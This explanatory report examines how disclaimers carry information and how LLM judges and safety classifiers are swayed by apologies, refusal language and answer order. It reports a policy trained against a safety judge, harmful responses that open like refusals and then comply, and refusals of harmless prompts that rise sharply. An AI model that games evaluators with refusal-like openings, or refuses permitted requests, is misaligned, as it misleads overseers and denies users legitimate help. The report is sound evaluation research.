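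### When a warning carries information

A warning helps users decide which answers to check only if it is more common on answers that need checking. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds that a warned answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | right)

If the warning appears on every answer, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay the same. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The user has time to check 17 of them, checks warned answers first, and always finds the error if there is one. The table compares three invented warnings:

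| Warning | Wrong answers with it | Right answers with it | Share of warned answers that are wrong | Errors found in 17 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% | 1.7 on average |
| Mainly on wrong answers | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 47% | 8 |
| Almost at random | 2 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 12% | 2 |

The second and third warnings both appear 17 times, and their wording could be identical. One flags most of the errors, while the other is barely better than a warning on every answer. Counting the disclaimers in an assistant's answers can't distinguish between them.

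A selective warning can also mislead users into assuming that answers without it are safe. Here, 2 of those 83 answers are wrong. A user who checked all 100 answers because every one carried a warning would find all 10 errors, so a universal warning can be better when checking is easy or mistakes are very dangerous.

An informative warning can vary with the harm an error could cause as well as with the error rate. A 2 percent chance of a fatal mistake about two medicines deserves a warning more than a 20 percent chance of a mistake about which one tastes worse.

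Even a warning unrelated to individual errors can be useful to someone who trusts an assistant too much. This is probably why the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment helped, since people who saw no hedges agreed with the assistant 81 percent of the time, although it was right only half the time. But a user needs to learn an assistant's general error rate only once, so repeating the same notice after that adds nothing.

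Training can make a useful warning almost uninformative. Suppose that before training, each wrong answer has an 80 percent chance of carrying the warning and each right answer a 10 percent chance, roughly as in the table's second row. A scorer then gives the warning a bonus of 0.5 on right and wrong answers alike. With β at 0.1, the amplification formula multiplies the odds of a warning by 148, so the warning now appears on 99.8 percent of wrong answers and 94 percent of right ones. About 10.5 percent of answers with the warning are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all answers.

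A penalty of the same size does the opposite. The few warnings that remain are more reliable, since about 80 percent of them are on wrong answers, but fewer than 3 percent of wrong answers still carry one. To keep the warning useful, the scorer would have to reward it on wrong answers and penalise it on right ones, which requires a way to identify wrong answers.

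## How surface markers mislead evaluations

User studies are slow and expensive, so developers mostly evaluate assistants with LLM judges and safety classifiers. If the evaluator rewards the same marker as the training score, the evaluation will repeat that score's error.

Suppose an assistant names a dangerous drug interaction in half of its answers both before and after training, while the share of answers with a disclaimer rises from 20 to 97 percent. If an evaluation judge gives 6 points for naming the interaction and 2 for including a disclaimer, the average score rises from 3.4 to 4.9, although no more users are told about the interaction. Using a different judge for the evaluation helps only if that judge doesn't also reward disclaimers.

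### An apology before the same answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how much such features affect judgments of safety. They used 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, and 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts written by safety annotators. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material. The rest concerned sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Human annotators had already decided which answer in each pair was safer.

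The researchers began an answer with the kind of apology that usually opens a refusal and left the rest unchanged. In one test, the judge compared this version with the original and could call a tie, which was the right verdict. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost. In the other, the judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how many percentage points a model's win rate changed when all its answers began with the apology.

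| Judge | Identical answers | Different models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
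| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

When two answers were identical except for an apology, nine judges strongly preferred the one with the apology, by up to 98 percent according to the paper's summary. Command R favoured the answer without it, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. Both models are made by Cohere, where the researchers worked.

The first column shows how consistently a judge prefers the apology, but not how much weight the judge gives it relative to other features. When nothing else differs, even a tiny preference can decide every comparison, just as a tiny bonus can decide a tied group in GRPO. The second column is closer to a real evaluation. The typical shift there was about 6 points, so a model that had won half of its comparisons would win 56 percent without removing anything harmful from its answers. Real models don't apologise before every answer. If one model's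 apology rate were 30 percentage points higher than another's, the same judge would give it an advantage of about 2 points, which could still decide a close ranking.

The order of the answers mattered more than the apology for seven of the judges, and it changed win rates by up to 29 points. An evaluator can cancel the order effect by judging each pair in both orders, but there is no equally simple way to correct for an apology that only one of the models tends to make.

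Not every marker of quality raised win rates. A made-up source lowered them or left them unchanged, and a closing offer of further help had almost no effect. Longer answers had no advantage either. Length changed no judge's win rates by more than about 2 points, and several judges slightly preferred the shorter of two otherwise equivalent answers. This is probably because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model make the answers wordier without adding information. In most other data, longer answers also contain more information, like the long answer about exercise in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The judges were also choosing the safer answer, and length may have more effect when judges assess general quality.

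### Why agreement with people hides the fault

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In this study, this method would have favoured the wrong judges. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but strongly preferred apologies, while Command R Plus had one of the two lowest rates of agreement but was the least affected by apologies.

To see how this can happen, suppose people label 100 pairs, and in 90 of them the safer answer is the one with an apology, because it is a refusal. A judge that looks only for apologies will agree with people 90 percent of the time. Correcting for chance doesn't expose it. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

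κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50 percent, this judge gets a κ of 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. Its mistake shows only when the answer with the apology is not the safer one.

Raw agreement is misleading for other reasons too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human votes from MT-Bench, a common test of chat models. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9 percent of the votes, but its κ was only 0.51. Across the judges, raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which raw agreement leaves out. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 84.9 percent agreement would give a κ of about 0.70.

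Human labels can often be guessed from surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors using only the form of two answers, such as their length. These reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes. RewardBench was designed to prevent this by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 percent of its pairs, so a judge could score higher by preferring shorter answers.

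They argue that a judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect what it is judging, and change after an edit that does. Most audits test only the first condition, which a judge could meet perfectly by giving every answer the same grade.

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges ignore irrelevant edits and respond to relevant ones, using scientific claims that might overstate their evidence. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the correct verdict. At settings where seven judges ignored 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits on average, they responded to only 31.9 percent of the relevant ones. They were worse at noticing when an edit made a claim more confident than when it made the claim cover more cases. Removing a hedge makes a claim more confident, so an evaluation could easily miss that training has removed a hedge the evidence required. The result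 partly reflects the strict settings, since a judge that must ignore nearly all irrelevant edits will also ignore some relevant ones.

### Disclaimers and newer judges

A more recent audit, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tested disclaimers directly and found that they did not mislead most judges. It added fixed pieces of text to 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public dataset, leaving the replies themselves unchanged, and eight judges labelled each version safe or unsafe. Adding a disclaimer changed between 0 and 2.8 percent of the judges' correct verdicts on harmful replies. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 stricter, so that the model caught ten harmful replies it had previously missed while still catching all those it had caught before.

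GPT-4o mini was a judge in both studies. It preferred the apology by 76 points in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparisons, but the disclaimer changed only 2.8 percent of its verdicts in the other study. The difference in format may explain much of this gap, because a slight preference is rarely enough to change the verdict on a clearly harmful reply to "safe". Alternatively, refusal language may affect this judge more than disclaimers do.

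Some of the other additions had much larger effects, but only on certain judges. The strongest changed 19.9 percent of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies and 0.4 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a shorter grading prompt that asked only about harmful content, the figure fell to 1.7 percent. The original prompt had also told it to judge content and not tone, so an instruction to ignore style can work, but developers need to test whether it does. Human annotators reviewed 100 of the changed verdicts and found that the judge was wrong in 90 and the dataset's label was wrong in the other ten.

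Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that safety classifiers can treat refusal language as a sign that a response is harmless. Training data may be the cause, since WildGuardMix, the training set for the classifier WildGuard, labels all 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts as harmless.

Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized judges, so their results may not apply to the best judges of 2026. Norman and colleagues tested leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The order of the answers still affected some judges, and GPT-5.4's choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 8.3 points. But Norman and colleagues didn't test apologies or disclaimers, so neither study shows whether leading judges still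 prefer an apology.

### Safety judges as rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a safety judge. They used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against Jev, a commercial judge that outputs only the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability.

A developer using such a judge would typically accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge, so harmful responses that Jev confidently passes never get a second check. Lee and colleagues used two other models as reference judges to track both the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed and its share of all remaining harm.

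In one run with the Llama model, about 1,030 of every 10,000 responses to harmful prompts were harmful early in training, and the judge, Jev, confidently passed 148 of them. Later, about 300 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 54. The number of harmful responses that Jev passed had fallen by almost two thirds, but the share it passed had risen from 14 to 18 percent. An auditor who measured only the share might have concluded that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

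The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and significantly in seven, by the main reference judge's count. The share rose in most of them. In a separate test on 801 harmful responses, adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim that the response was safe also had little effect, changing at most 1.7 percent of Jev's "harmful" verdicts and none of the confident ones. However, the question put to Jev included an instruction to ignore any claims a response made about its own safety.

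Some of the reduction in harm may have come from more refusals. When the Qwen model was trained on this reward alone, its refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts rose from 18 percent to 48 percent in one run and 77 percent in another.

When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1, the amount of passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Both models still did better than the original on HarmBench, a standard test with harmful requests, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed this increase.

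They also replaced Jev with WildGuard. Passed harm barely changed according to the main reference judge's labels, but according to the other judge's labels it doubled in one of the two runs, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind the rise opened like refusals and then complied, which would fit the one-sided labels in WildGuard's training data. The main reference judge labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so an evaluation that relied on it would have missed most of them. But nobody checked these responses by hand, and the evidence comes from one run.

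### Panels and shared blind spots

Using several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of answers, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4 percent. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20 percent.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels of model judges. The best combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because some models' biases would offset others'. This panel was much less sensitive to added features than most single judges, and it agreed with people about as often as the best single judge did. But apologies and answer order still affected it, and it might do less well on new data because the researchers used the same tests to choose its members.

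Repeated votes from the same judge help even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of difficult comparisons. Panels of different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Safety classifiers share errors too. On a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful ones. At comparable confidence, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the classifiers' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about 3.

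Stronger judges may not fix this. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 responses from late in training. Jev had confidently passed ten of the responses that people labelled harmful in the end. GPT-4o mini caught none of those ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. This is the most recent test of leading judges in these studies, but ten responses is a very small sample. The two annotators also never agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so the responses may be borderline.

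The reference judges also made the opposite mistake. When Jev passed a response and the main reference judge flagged it, people labelled the response harmful only 13.3 percent of the time. Disagreement between two judges can help an evaluator find suspicious answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

### Scoring empathy apart from crisis detection

A score that combines several qualities can hide a problem, even when the judge is reliable. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. To test this complaint, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored empathy separately from five other qualities, including crisis detection and the safety of advice.

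A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations about mental health or companionship, each with ten messages from the user. Three OpenAI models answered every conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 responses. An LLM judge then scored each response from 1 to 10:

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
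| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the weighted total were not statistically significant. Crisis detection improved significantly and advice safety declined significantly, so the total hid two opposite changes.

Averages over a conversation can also hide failures. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection but only 3.6 in the second and third turns. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 in every turn. A late referral to a crisis line can raise the average for a conversation without making up for an early warning sign the model missed.

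The study's weakness is its judge, because Keeman and Keeman collected no expert ratings to compare with its scores, and the first author's company owns the scoring platform. They cite the apology results and hope that detailed clinical criteria reduce such biases, but they didn't test this with counterfactual pairs. The judge might give a high empathy score for stock phrases of sympathy, or a high crisis score for a routine hotline number. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a later judge from the same company, says that validation by several human raters has not yet been done.

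The study can't explain why users missed GPT-4o either, because it included no real users and none of its six scores measured flattery separately. The user messages were also fixed in advance, so none of them were replies to what the model said.

### A worked evaluation

In a hypothetical example, a developer retrains an assistant that answers questions about medicines. An LLM judge scores the old version at 60 out of 100 and the new one at 70, but the share of answers with a disclaimer has also risen, from 20 to 90 percent. The developer wants to know how much of the improvement is real.

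The easiest check is to have the judge score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include a disclaimer. "I'm not a doctor" and "ask your pharmacist" need separate pairs. The developer also removes the drug interaction from some answers, because a good judge should score those much lower. If a disclaimer adds 8 points on average and the share of answers containing it rises by 70 percentage points, its spread explains 5.6 of the 10 points gained. This check covers only the markers that someone thought to test, and it can't show whether the disclaimer deserves the 8 points.

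The developer then deletes the disclaimers from all the answers and has the same judge score them again. The scores fall to 58.4 and 62.8, leaving a gain of 4.4 points. This remaining gain may come from better content or from another marker, such as a warmer tone, which is harder to delete because it runs through the whole answer.

A scorer unrelated to the training score can help separate these explanations. Pharmacists who don't know which version wrote an answer check whether it names the interaction and tells the user not to combine the medicines. They find that 62 percent of the old answers and 63 percent of the new ones do both. A judge from another company would cost less, but it could make the same errors as the first judge. The pharmacists assess only what is on their checklist, and their results don't show whether users understand the warning or act on it.

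To measure the outcome, the developer randomly assigns people to read an answer from the old version, the new version, or the new version without its disclaimers, then asks them what they would do with the two medicines.

| Measure | Old version | New version | New version without disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's score | 60 | 70 | 62.8 |
| Answers with the full warning | 62% | 63% | 63% |
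| People who would combine the medicines | 20% | 15% | 19% |

In this example the disclaimers helped, probably because some people decided to ask a pharmacist. A developer who had relied only on the pharmacists' check might have removed the disclaimers.

The user study needs about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 15 and 19 percent. It measures only what people say they would do after reading one answer, while regular users may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day. It should also include medicines that are safe to combine, because a test with only dangerous combinations would miss the harm done when a disclaimer makes people skip a treatment they need.
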